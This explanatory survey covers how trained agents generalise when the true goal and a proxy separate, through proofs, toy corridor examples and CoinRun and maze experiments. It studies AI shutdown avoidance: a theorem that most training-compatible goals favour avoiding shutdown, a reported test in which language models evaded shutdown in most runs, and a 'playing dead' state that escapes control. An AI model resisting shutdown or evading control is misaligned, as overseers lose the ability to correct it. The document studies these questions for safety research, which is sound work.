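In the corridor, the regret estimator detects incoherent failure but misses competent proxy pursuit. Suppose an agent that always walks right meets a level with the coin on the left for the first time. Its highest return and latest average there are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 0.81. An agent that steps at random averages 0.26 but will eventually walk straight to the coin and earn 0.81. Its estimated regret is then 0.55, which is correct. The estimator misses the first agent's regret because always walking right keeps that agent from discovering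 what it could have earned. Some exploration would reduce this problem, though less so where success takes many correct steps.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments get larger. Their proposed estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, outperformed the existing ones in their experiments. Better estimates would bring practice closer to Theorem 2, but wouldn't make Theorem 1 more predictive.

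### From possibility to prediction

A prediction requires some account of which high-return policy training finds. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, provide one for an idealized learner that weighs regret against complexity. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient λ, which is low when many nearby settings of the network's parameters perform almost equally well. After n episodes, the learner prefers the policy with the lower value of

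$$n\,G+\lambda\ln n,$$

where G is the policy's regret in training. (The full formula has further terms that matter less as n grows.) Because n grows faster than ln n, the learner begins with simple policies and moves to more complex ones if they have lower regret. If one policy is simpler by Δλ but has a regret that is higher by ΔG, the switch comes when n/ln n = Δλ/ΔG.

Suppose seeking the coin in the corridor has a coefficient 30 higher than always walking right. With an α of 0.01, always walking right has a training regret of 0.0081, and the learner prefers it for about 39,000 episodes. With an α of 0.001, the learner prefers it for about 485,000 episodes. Making the distinguishing levels ten times rarer thus makes proxy pursuit last about twelve times as long.

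The theory may also distinguish between the proxy pursuer and the pacing agent, which have the same training regret. An agent that always walks right needs no information about the coin, while one that paces only when the coin is on the left must detect where it is. If the local learning coefficient reflects this difference, the theory predicts proxy pursuit rather than pacing.

Elliott and colleagues tested their theory in a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. Early in training, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability. It then learned to move reliably towards the top left, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change, while the estimated complexity rose. This supports the prediction that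 agents learn a simple proxy first, at least where the proxy is to move in two fixed directions. The theorem applies to the idealized learner, and its exact relation to ordinary gradient descent is still an open problem.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested directly whether agents' choices are coherent. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained some of them on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which it reached first. Training had placed no constraint on these choices. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for every object using three-quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.7%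 of the time, compared with about 50% if the choices had followed no consistent order.

The agents' preferences also had identifiable causes. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. Brown and Young used these patterns to build a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history, which Theorem 1 can't do. Their accuracy figure measures whether the agents' choices were consistent, but not how often they reached either object before time ran out. The new mazes contained different objects but were otherwise like the old ones, so the experiment changed what the agents could pursue much more than it tested their ability to navigate.

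## What follows if the learned goal is drawn at random from those that fit training?

The simplest assumption about which solution training finds is that all solutions that fit the training data are equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply this to goals. They assume that training gives the agent a goal drawn at random from the reward functions that fit its training behaviour, and derive that the agent will probably avoid shutting down in a new situation.

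### Which goals fit training?

Krakovna and Kramar divide the possible states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in the visited states are optimal.

In CoinRun, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, but the definition admits far more goals than these. Rewards in unvisited states make no difference to what the agent earned in training, so a goal stays in the set however we rearrange them. (Strictly, this also requires that the agent couldn't have reached the unvisited states from the visited ones. Otherwise, moving a large reward to an unvisited state could make the agent's training behaviour suboptimal. The corridor meets this condition, because the coin never moves during an episode.)

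### Swapping two rewards

In the shutdown setting, the agent is in a state it has never visited. One action leads to a terminal state, where the agent collects a reward once and the episode ends. The other actions never lead back to a state from training. No reward is negative. Some of the states these other actions can lead to are recurrent, meaning that the agent has a policy that is certain to keep returning to them.

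For example, suppose the agent can press an off switch or enter one of nine rooms, each one step away, and can stay in a room forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 per step in a room is worth 10 in total, while a one-time reward of 1 for being off is worth 1. If the goal gives 5 for being off and 0.3 per step in any room, shutting down earns 5 and staying in a room earns 3, so the agent shuts down. If the rewards of the off state and the first room are swapped, staying in that room earns 50 and shutting down earns 0.3, so the agent enters that room.

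The swap works for any goal that favours shutdown. Let V be the discounted number of visits that the agent can make to a recurrent state, which is 10 for each room in the example. If shutting down is optimal, its reward must be at least V times the room's. Provided V is greater than 1, this makes the off state's reward the larger of the two, and the swap then gives the larger reward to the state that the agent can revisit:

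$$\text{before: } r_{\text{off}}\ge V\,r_{\text{room}},\ \text{so } r_{\text{off}}>r_{\text{room}};\qquad \text{after: } V\,r_{\text{off}}>r_{\text{off}}>r_{\text{room}}.$$

(The exception is a goal that gives both states 0, since swapping two zeros changes nothing.)

A high discount factor matters because V must exceed 1. If the agent needs k steps to reach a room and can then stay, V is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.5, V exceeds 1 only for rooms one step away, but the limit rises to 22 steps at 0.9 and 459 steps at 0.99. A swap can therefore redirect an agent to more states if the agent gives more weight to distant rewards.

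### From one swap to a share of goals

With nine rooms, each goal that favours shutdown has nine variants that don't, one for each room. No two shutdown goals share a variant, because the room involved in the swap has a higher reward than any other room in that variant, so we can identify the swap and undo it. At least nine goals therefore avoid shutdown for every one that favours it, a share of at least 90%. With n recurrent states for which V is greater than 1, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

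The counting step comes from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a decision procedure retargetable if rearranging its inputs, such as the rewards, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. They prove that if n different rearrangements do this for every input that leads to the first set, and never produce the same input twice, then at least n times as many inputs lead to the second set. In their example, Pac-Man can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, of which two make death the best choice and four make one of the fruits best.

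The share is a minimum, because some goals avoid shutdown both before and after a swap. For example, an agent that gets 5 for being off and 1 per step in a room prefers the room before and after the swap. If all ten rewards in the nine-room example were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent would shut down only when the off state's reward was at least ten times that of every room, which happens once in ten billion draws.

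### Where does competence enter?

Krakovna and Kramar define the agent's decision function as one that produces an optimal policy "on the training data". But their proof applies the function in the new state, where they infer from "shutting down is no longer optimal" that "the agent doesn't shut down". The definition doesn't justify this inference, because it also allows an agent that acts optimally in training but shuts down whenever its surroundings are unfamiliar.

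The theorem therefore needs a stronger premise, that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal even in states it has never seen. The paper's closing list of simplifying assumptions includes learning a goal during training, but it does not separately mention optimal pursuit of that goal after the shift. Because the theorem assumes coherence after the shift, it can't count as evidence that agents will stay coherent.

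The model draws the agent's rewards in new states at random but assumes that the agent knows exactly where its actions lead there. This is a strong assumption, because the agent has no experience of either the rewards or the transitions in those states. Suppose the agent also had to guess which of ten buttons leads to which room and which one turns it off. Whatever its goal, its first press would reach it one time in ten, the same rate as pressing a button at random, and would miss the off switch nine times in ten. A 90% rate of avoiding shutdown would therefore not show that agents were pursuing goals.

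Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't require optimal choices and covers even a procedure that ignores rewards and picks its final outcome at random. But such a procedure still has to bring about the outcome it picks, which they compare to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. They also argue that an agent needs skill to be retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no rearrangement of the rewards for collecting items can send it elsewhere.

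### An arbitrary goal instead of the expected proxy

In the original corridor, moving the coin makes every state in the test new, so training does not constrain any of their rewards. The agent can return to any of the five inner cells every two steps, but it cannot do this at either end. By the theorem, at least five-sixths of the goals compatible with training would make an agent in cell 1, right next to the coin, move away from it.

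Few of these agents would go to the right end. If the reward in each cell is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best policy stays inside the corridor forever in more than 98% of draws. The random-goal model therefore predicts pacing. The agent would be skillfully pursuing an arbitrary goal, but an observer who considered only plausible goals would mistake this for incoherent failure.

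Trained agents don't scatter in this way. Langosco and colleagues' agents ran to the end of the level. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 maze agents that differed only in their random seed, and most stayed capable and strongly preferred the same unintended object. The theorem can predict what most possible goals have in common, such as a reason to keep the episode going, but not which proxy training will favour, because the random draw removes the inductive bias that would favour one.

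### Thorstad's objection

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all goals that fit training are equally likely. His example is someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. They could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. If past experience didn't constrain what people do in new situations, each of these would have a one in four chance. But someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. Thorstad argues that current AI systems likewise learn features, such as what theft is, that carry over to new cases. In the same way, an agent could work out that it should honour a request to shut down.

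In another paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he shows that such counts depend on how we describe the environment. We could replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states, all one step away like the nine rooms, the same symmetry implies that about 91% of goals favour entering it. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but points out that it gives up the counting argument, which depends on letting each state's reward vary independently.

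The objection is correct if the 90% figure is read as a forecast for real agents. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among their simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely each one is to hold, so they don't claim that it is realistic. Their other assumptions are a finite set of states and actions, rewards that are never negative, a high discount factor, and a shift so large that no training state can be reached from the new state.

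A weaker version of the argument still holds when goals depend on features. Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward function that gives a fixed value to each kind of item in Montezuma's Revenge. If a capable algorithm stays in the first room because a key is worth more than a sword, swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. Similarly, swapping the corridor planner's weights of 0.3 on the coin and 0.7 on the right end leaves its training behaviour unchanged but sends it from cell 3 to the coin in the test. With only one swap instead of many, the guaranteed share falls to a half.

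The features that carry over also needn't be the ones the designers wanted. An agent that learned "go to the right end" keeps that goal in the test as reliably as one that learned "go to the coin". Thorstad's point thus makes proxy pursuit easier to predict, but not less likely in general. For shutdown, much depends on whether training has taught the agent anything relevant. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience with shutdown requests, but notes that this would be a separate argument, which the theorem doesn't support.

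Existing shutdown tests don't settle the matter because they study goals given to the agent in context, while the theorem concerns misaligned goals acquired in training. In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, but they were pursuing a task from their instructions. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests whether agents comply with shutdown requests, acknowledges the same limitation.

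### Does safe behaviour survive a small shift?

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies small changes to the environment instead of a jump to entirely new states. It measures the distance between two environments by how much their rewards and transitions differ, and calls a state safe if the agent has shut down or otherwise can't escape human control. Suppose that in the first environment, every policy within ε of the best return reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. The paper proves that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best return reaches one in at most N + 1 steps on average.

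The guarantee requires that no unsafe state in the new environment closely resembles a safe one. Without this condition, an arbitrarily small change can remove the safety altogether. In the paper's "playing dead" counterexample, the agent goes to a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown, but it has a small chance of escaping at each step. Every nearly optimal policy uses this state and never shuts down.

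Like the theorem about random goals, this result assumes the agent is competent in the new environment. It also assumes a known reward function, so it does not cover an agent that has learned a different goal.

Their second result needs neither assumption. It concerns a fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its input, as a language model's do, and it limits how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the environment changes. The limit depends on a number λ, which is close to 1 when the agent takes a long time to shut down. With one safe state, the probability can fall by at most

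$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

times the size of the change, as long as the change is small enough. If λ is 0.9, this factor is 110, so a change of size 0.001 could lower the probability by up to 0.11. If λ is 0.99, the factor is 10,100 and the same change has no useful limit. Gunter and colleagues warn that the changes their theorems permit may be too small to matter in practice. They also point out that an agent can count as safe by their definition even if it resists shutdown for a while first.

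## When do formal models predict incoherent failure instead?

The theorem about randomly drawn goals assumes that the agent still acts skilfully after the shift. Other models drop that assumption and derive aimless behaviour from how an agent stores what it learned, how it learned it, or how unsure it is about its surroundings.

### A lookup table with untouched entries

The simplest learner keeps a table with one row for each combination of the agent's cell and the coin's cell. Each row holds one score for stepping left and one for stepping right. Training in the corridor changes only the rows with the coin in cell 6. In the test the coin is in cell 0, so the agent uses rows that still hold their starting values. If those values are equal and the agent breaks ties at random, it behaves exactly like the random walker in the first corridor example.

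By symmetry, the walk ends at the coin half the time. Let t(x) be the average number of steps from cell x to either end. Since each step leads to one of the two neighbouring cells,

$$t(x)=1+\tfrac12 t(x-1)+\tfrac12 t(x+1),\qquad t(0)=t(6)=0.$$

The solution is t(x) = x(6 − x), which is 9 steps from cell 3.

To find the return, suppose at first that both ends pay 1. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the expected returns from cells that are one, two and three steps from the nearest end. Then

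$$u_1=0.5+0.45\,u_2,\qquad u_2=0.45\,(u_1+u_3),\qquad u_3=0.9\,u_2,$$

which gives u₃ = 0.516. Only one end really has the coin, so the expected return from cell 3 is half of this, 0.26.

The competent proxy pursuer earns 0, and the random walker's advantage over it shrinks as the corridor grows. With each end ten steps away, the random walk takes 100 steps on average and earns 0.01, while the best policy earns 0.39. A low score on the true goal is a poor measure of lost skill, because the random walker still outscores the competent agent. A score reliably below the random walker's even suggests that the agent is doing something regular, whether it is pursuing a proxy or just pacing.

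The random walk also depends on how the agent breaks ties. If the starting values differ slightly at random, the agent has a fixed but arbitrary preference in each cell. It then reaches the coin or the empty end, each with probability 1/8. Otherwise, it paces forever between two neighbouring cells. Its expected return is 0.10.

Neural networks can contain parts that work like this table. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on networks that represent each entity by its own adjustable numbers. Fitting the numbers for one entity provides no information about one that never appeared in training. A network with a separate set of numbers for each coin position would have the same problem in the corridor.

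### Errors that compound

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains an agent to predict an expert's action in each state the expert visited. Even if the level stays the same, one mistake can take the agent to a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to copy, so the agent causes its own distribution shift. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

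Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert, averaged over the states on the expert's path. The chance that the learner ever leaves that path is at most Tε, and leaving it costs at most T, so

$$\text{extra cost}\le T\varepsilon\times T=T^2\varepsilon.$$

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is the highest possible cost. A clone that agrees with the expert 99% of the time is therefore not guaranteed to do better than total failure.

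The number of failed steps depends on when the errors occur. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) analyzes the case where the chance of an error, ε, is the same at every step. The first error then occurs at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that never recovers fails on T − t + 1 steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, it fails on about 37 steps on average. A learner that always errs on the first step, but would copy the expert perfectly on the other 99, also has an average error of 0.01, yet it fails on all 100 steps.

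The compounding-error bound assumes only that every step off the expert's path may incur the maximum loss. The bound is the same whether the learner acts erratically, repeats one movement or heads purposefully for the wrong place. We can therefore predict incoherent failure from compounding errors only if we also assume that the learner acts unreliably in unfamiliar states.

Interactive training gives the learner practice in those states. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents the DAgger algorithm, in which the learner acts and the expert records what it would have done in each state the learner reached. The learner then retrains on all the data collected. Suppose the trained learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states it visits itself, and one mistake adds at most u to the cost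 if the expert takes over afterwards. The learner's cost over T steps then exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

The proof starts with the expert in control for all T steps, then hands the steps to the learner one at a time. Each handover adds at most uε to the expected cost. If the expert could recover from any mistake at a cost of 3, the learner in the example would lose at most 3 instead of 100. If a mistake is irreversible, like driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

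Quadratic growth is a worst case, and cloning can avoid it too. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed this for a learner that is trained with log loss, can represent the expert's policy exactly, and uses the same parameters at every step. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, found that interaction can still help a learner too simple to represent that policy. Their algorithm needs to represent only the returns from taking each action and then letting the expert act. It outperformed cloning and DAgger, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

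### Outputs that fade to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that neural networks' outputs tend to approach a constant on strange inputs, rather than becoming erratic as researchers often expect. This constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing its input. For a classifier, that means giving each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

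They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and used three different loss functions. The test inputs included blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects and skin photographs from other countries. To measure how much each test set differed from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the networks' outputs usually were to the constant.

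Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers, called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly only to the few directions that training inputs use. An unfamiliar input lies largely outside those directions, so the multiplication shrinks it. If each of ten layers preserved 80% of the signal, only 11% would reach the output. The biases don't shrink, so they increasingly determine the result. Kang and colleagues calculated what the biases alone would produce in their networks and found that it was close to the best constant prediction.

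Their theory covers a simpler setting: a deep network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), trained with very small gradient steps to separate two classes. This training favours weight matrices that respond almost entirely to one direction, especially in deep and wide networks. If unfamiliar inputs have only a small component in that direction in at least one layer, the output must be small, but the theory doesn't prove that they will. The final bias matches the best constant prediction only if the training examples closest to the decision boundary have roughly the same mix of classes as the rest.

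Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. When an algorithm altered images of digits to fool the network, the images produced larger signals than ordinary digits and moved the output away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces for an age-prediction network. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise strongly activated a proxy feature instead of weakening the network's signals.

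Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) found another limit in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. They proved that an infinitely wide ReLU network can produce arbitrarily large outputs far from its training data. Adding one layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size, keeps the outputs bounded. They suggest the two results are compatible because, when inputs have very many dimensions, a network can be nearly constant over much of the unfamiliar region and grow only further out.

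A later paper, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), shows that training can determine the constant. On unfamiliar questions, the language model Llama 2 7B falls back on whatever worked best for the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. In one experiment, reinforcement learning gave +2 for a correct answer to a four-way multiple-choice question and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When declining to answer also scored −3, the model increasingly guessed at random as the questions became less familiar. When declining scored 0, it increasingly declined.

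### When a constant action looks like a goal

None of these experiments involved an agent that acts over many steps, and the 2023 paper leaves that case to future work. If the same tendency holds for a policy trained to copy actions, the constant output it falls back on will be the mix of actions it saw in training. In a maze where training used all four directions equally, the agent would wander at random. In the corridor, every training step went right, so the agent would walk to the empty end. The linear reactive policy does the same when an unfamiliar input removes its coin signal.

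The corridor can't distinguish this reflex from pursuit of cell 6, as the agents-and-devices test showed, but a level with an obstacle can. Suppose the agent starts inside a U-shaped barrier that opens only to the left, in a two-dimensional level. An agent pursuing the right end backs out and goes round, while one that always moves right pushes against the barrier forever. A slightly better reflex, such as "go right, or up if something is in the way", gets stuck in the corner. The test is fair only if the agent mastered similar detours in training, because otherwise an agent pursuing the right end could get stuck for lack of skill.

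Vision-language-action models control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. When the benchmark *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) moved an object from its usual position, the arm reached for the old position, even if the object had moved only slightly. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a model told to pick up tomato sauce still made its original movement towards the butter. Both look like pursuit of an old target, but *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) proposes that such a model may learn movements tied to fixed coordinates and use the scene to select one. Blocking the usual path would help show whether the arm is aiming for a place or replaying a movement.

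### Randomness as a sensible response to uncertainty

An agent may also act at random because this is the best it can do with what it knows. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, point out that limited training leaves several environments plausible, even if the agent can see its whole state. They model this as an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden fact is which environment the agent is in. At the start of each episode, chance picks an environment M from the agent's beliefs given its training data D, and M stays fixed until the episode ends. The agent should choose the policy π that maximizes

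$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in environment M. If the agent's prior beliefs are accurate, this is also its expected return in the test.

In Ghosh and colleagues' main example, an agent must keep guessing what an image shows until it is right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. In training, the best policy is to give the correct label at once. They trained an agent with the standard algorithm DQN, and when the agent mislabelled a new image, it repeated that guess forever. An agent that switched to random guesses after its first mistake did better, although its training performance was identical.

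The best policy is to try the labels in order of probability and never repeat one. If the agent has no memory, it should choose at random. Suppose label i is correct with probability $p_i$ and the agent guesses it with probability $q_i$ each time. If label i is correct, the agent needs $1/q_i$ guesses on average. It should therefore minimize

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i q_i=1,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q_i\propto\sqrt{p_i}.$$

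With two labels at 80% and 20%, an agent without memory should guess the likelier one two-thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 guesses on average. If it always guessed the likelier label, it might never succeed. An agent with memory needs 1.2 guesses on average.

Such an agent could seem incompetent to an observer who knows the correct label, but its randomness reflects its uncertainty. General-purpose methods that add randomness in training don't have this property, and Ghosh and colleagues proved that these methods can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Their own method trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalizes disagreement between them, and combines them so that it keeps any action at least one of them favours. On new levels, it did better than PPO, a standard algorithm, in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. When PPO trained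 on only 50 mazes, its score in new mazes fell until it was worse than that of the random policy it started from.

Uncertainty justifies only some kinds of random behaviour. In a dark corridor, where the agent can't see the coin, it may pick an end at random, but it should then walk straight there, which earns 0.405 on average, compared with 0.26 for stepping at random. If the episode continued after a visit to the empty end, an agent with memory could walk to one end and turn round if the coin wasn't there, earning 0.62 on average. When the coin is on the left, such an agent may start with three steps to the right, just as a proxy pursuer would.

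### What turns incoherent failure into proxy pursuit?

The lookup table becomes a competent proxy pursuer if we remove the coin's position from it. The rows for cells 3, 4 and 5 then hold what the agent learned in training, so it walks right wherever the coin is. More generally, behaviour carries over when the agent's inputs in the test resemble those in training. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with a network that learns the sine function between −π and π. The network fails outside that range when its input is the raw number x, but when its inputs are sin x and cos x, every new point falls on the circle covered in training. For the corridor agent, "distance to the right end" takes the same values in the test as in training, whereas "coin on the left" is new. A policy based on the distance will stay competent and pursue the proxy.

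Similarly, a network reverts to a constant only when the input lacks the features it responds to. A familiar coin in a new place is much less strange than a blurred or heavily distorted image, so the network may still recognize the walls and the way to the right end. Even a badly distorted input can activate a proxy, as with the network that seemed to mistake noise for wrinkles.

An uncertain agent has no reason to mix its actions if one policy is best in every environment it considers plausible. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a policy that is best in many of these environments, but not all, can still do badly. After training with the coin always on the right, an agent might consider only environments that reward cell 6. It would then walk confidently to cell 6 even if the coin were elsewhere.

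In imitation learning, interactive training is a remedy for incoherence, but it can also strengthen the proxy. If the learner strays into cell 1 or 2 during training, the expert tells it to go right, because that is where the coin is. These corrections teach the learner to recover from its mistakes, but every one is consistent with both seeking the coin and seeking the right end. If the learner's policy ignores the coin, interactive training will make it better at reaching the right end from any cell in the corridor, even when the coin isn't there.

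## What do trained agents do when goal and proxy separate?

In CoinRun, the game the corridor example is based on, trained networks mostly behave like the corridor's proxy pursuer. Langosco and colleagues started their agent at the left end of a level full of enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 for reaching a coin, which in training was always against the wall at the right end. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

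The agent had trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Langosco and colleagues think agents need such variety to pursue a proxy competently, because those trained with too little variety tend to memorize action sequences that fail in new levels.

### Did the coin still matter?

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that 2% was the smallest share tried, and some of the later gridworlds needed 10%.

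The chart of these results shows both kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end. In proxy pursuit, it missed the coin and reached the end. But the chart shows capability failures from levels like those in training and proxy pursuit from the test levels, so it doesn't show how often agents died or got stuck once the coin had moved.

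An agent that can't see the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the experimenters measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. The agent trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin may still have had a slight influence on its behavior.

Shah and colleagues found no such influence when they repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Averaged over ten training runs, the reward was almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. Their agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only its last fifth.

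### Mazes, keys and chests

An agent could get through much of CoinRun by pressing right and jumping over obstacles, so a maze is a stricter test of whether an agent is heading for a place. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the mice kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably predicted where the cheese was.

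In a second maze experiment, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. Training gave it no reason to prefer either object, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to seek lines.

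Brown and Young found the opposite preference in their mazes, where shape usually mattered more than colour. In their model, each feature has a fitted strength, and training on an object divides its value among its features roughly in proportion to those strengths, much as larger features get more of the credit in the linear models. Crosses have a strength of 8.9, red 4.5 and black, the colour of the walls, 1.6. If an agent with no initial preferences trains on a red cross, the fitted model gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond 29%. Which feature matters more depends on the particular colour and shape. Diamonds have a strength of 3.5, which is lower than red's, and an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

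Langosco and colleagues' last game works like the later Keys and Chests gridworld. The agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

The game also displays the collected keys in the top right of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures. This behaviour is hard to classify. The agent was heading for keys but gained none, so it would score badly on both the proxy and the true goal, and an observer who looked only at the scores would call it incoherent.

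### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

The training algorithm, PPO, trains an actor and a critic that share most of one network. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates future reward, and PPO uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better than expected.

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to associate reward with the end of the level.

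They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been pursuing the states to which the critic assigned high value, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being next to the wall. This difference isn't visible in ordinary levels because a solid wall stops the agent where the critic's estimate is highest.

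The result makes it harder to say that training gave the agent one goal. The critic plays no part in choosing actions after training, so the actor wasn't acting against its own preferences. But a planner that used this critic to score its plans would have run to the wall and stayed there. The same training would then have produced two agents with different proxies. The behavioural definition of competent proxy pursuit avoids this difficulty because it concerns only what the agent does.

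The permeable wall experiment also doesn't show whether the actor was pursuing a goal or just had a habit of pressing right. Settling that question would take a level like the one with the U-shaped barrier.

### A mouse drawn to both cheese and corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' trained mice. In training, the cheese had been in the top right 5-by-5 block of the maze. The researchers analysed about 5,000 new mazes in which the cheese was outside this block and the mouse had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the top right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

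A simple statistical model predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. It used only three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when these distances were short.

The corridor planner with weights on both the coin and the right end also chooses differently from different places, but its choice depends only on the number of steps, because discounting depends on time. Once the number of steps is known, straight-line distance shouldn't affect the choice. Peli Grietzer, one of the paper's authors, argued in a follow-up post that it does affect the mouse's choices, which counts against a simple goal with one fixed value for cheese and another for the corner. The evidence is stronger for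 the distance from cheese to corner than for the distance from fork to cheese, which did not improve predictions in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Grietzer calls the statistics non-rigorous and accepts that a more complex goal might fit, such as one that rewards the mouse at every step for being near the corner.

Mini and colleagues also found that, of the network's 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, 11 track where the cheese is. To test whether the mouse uses these channels, they replaced the values in them with values recorded in another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

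Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the mouse to the matching place in the maze, although this worked less well for places far from its usual route to the corner. The mouse still found its way through the maze, so the researchers had redirected its skill without retraining it.

They could also separately change how strongly the cheese and the corner attracted the mouse. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracting the difference made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. Turner describes a similar edit that draws the mouse to the top right corner, and the two edits work together. But adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner edit didn't make it avoid the corner.

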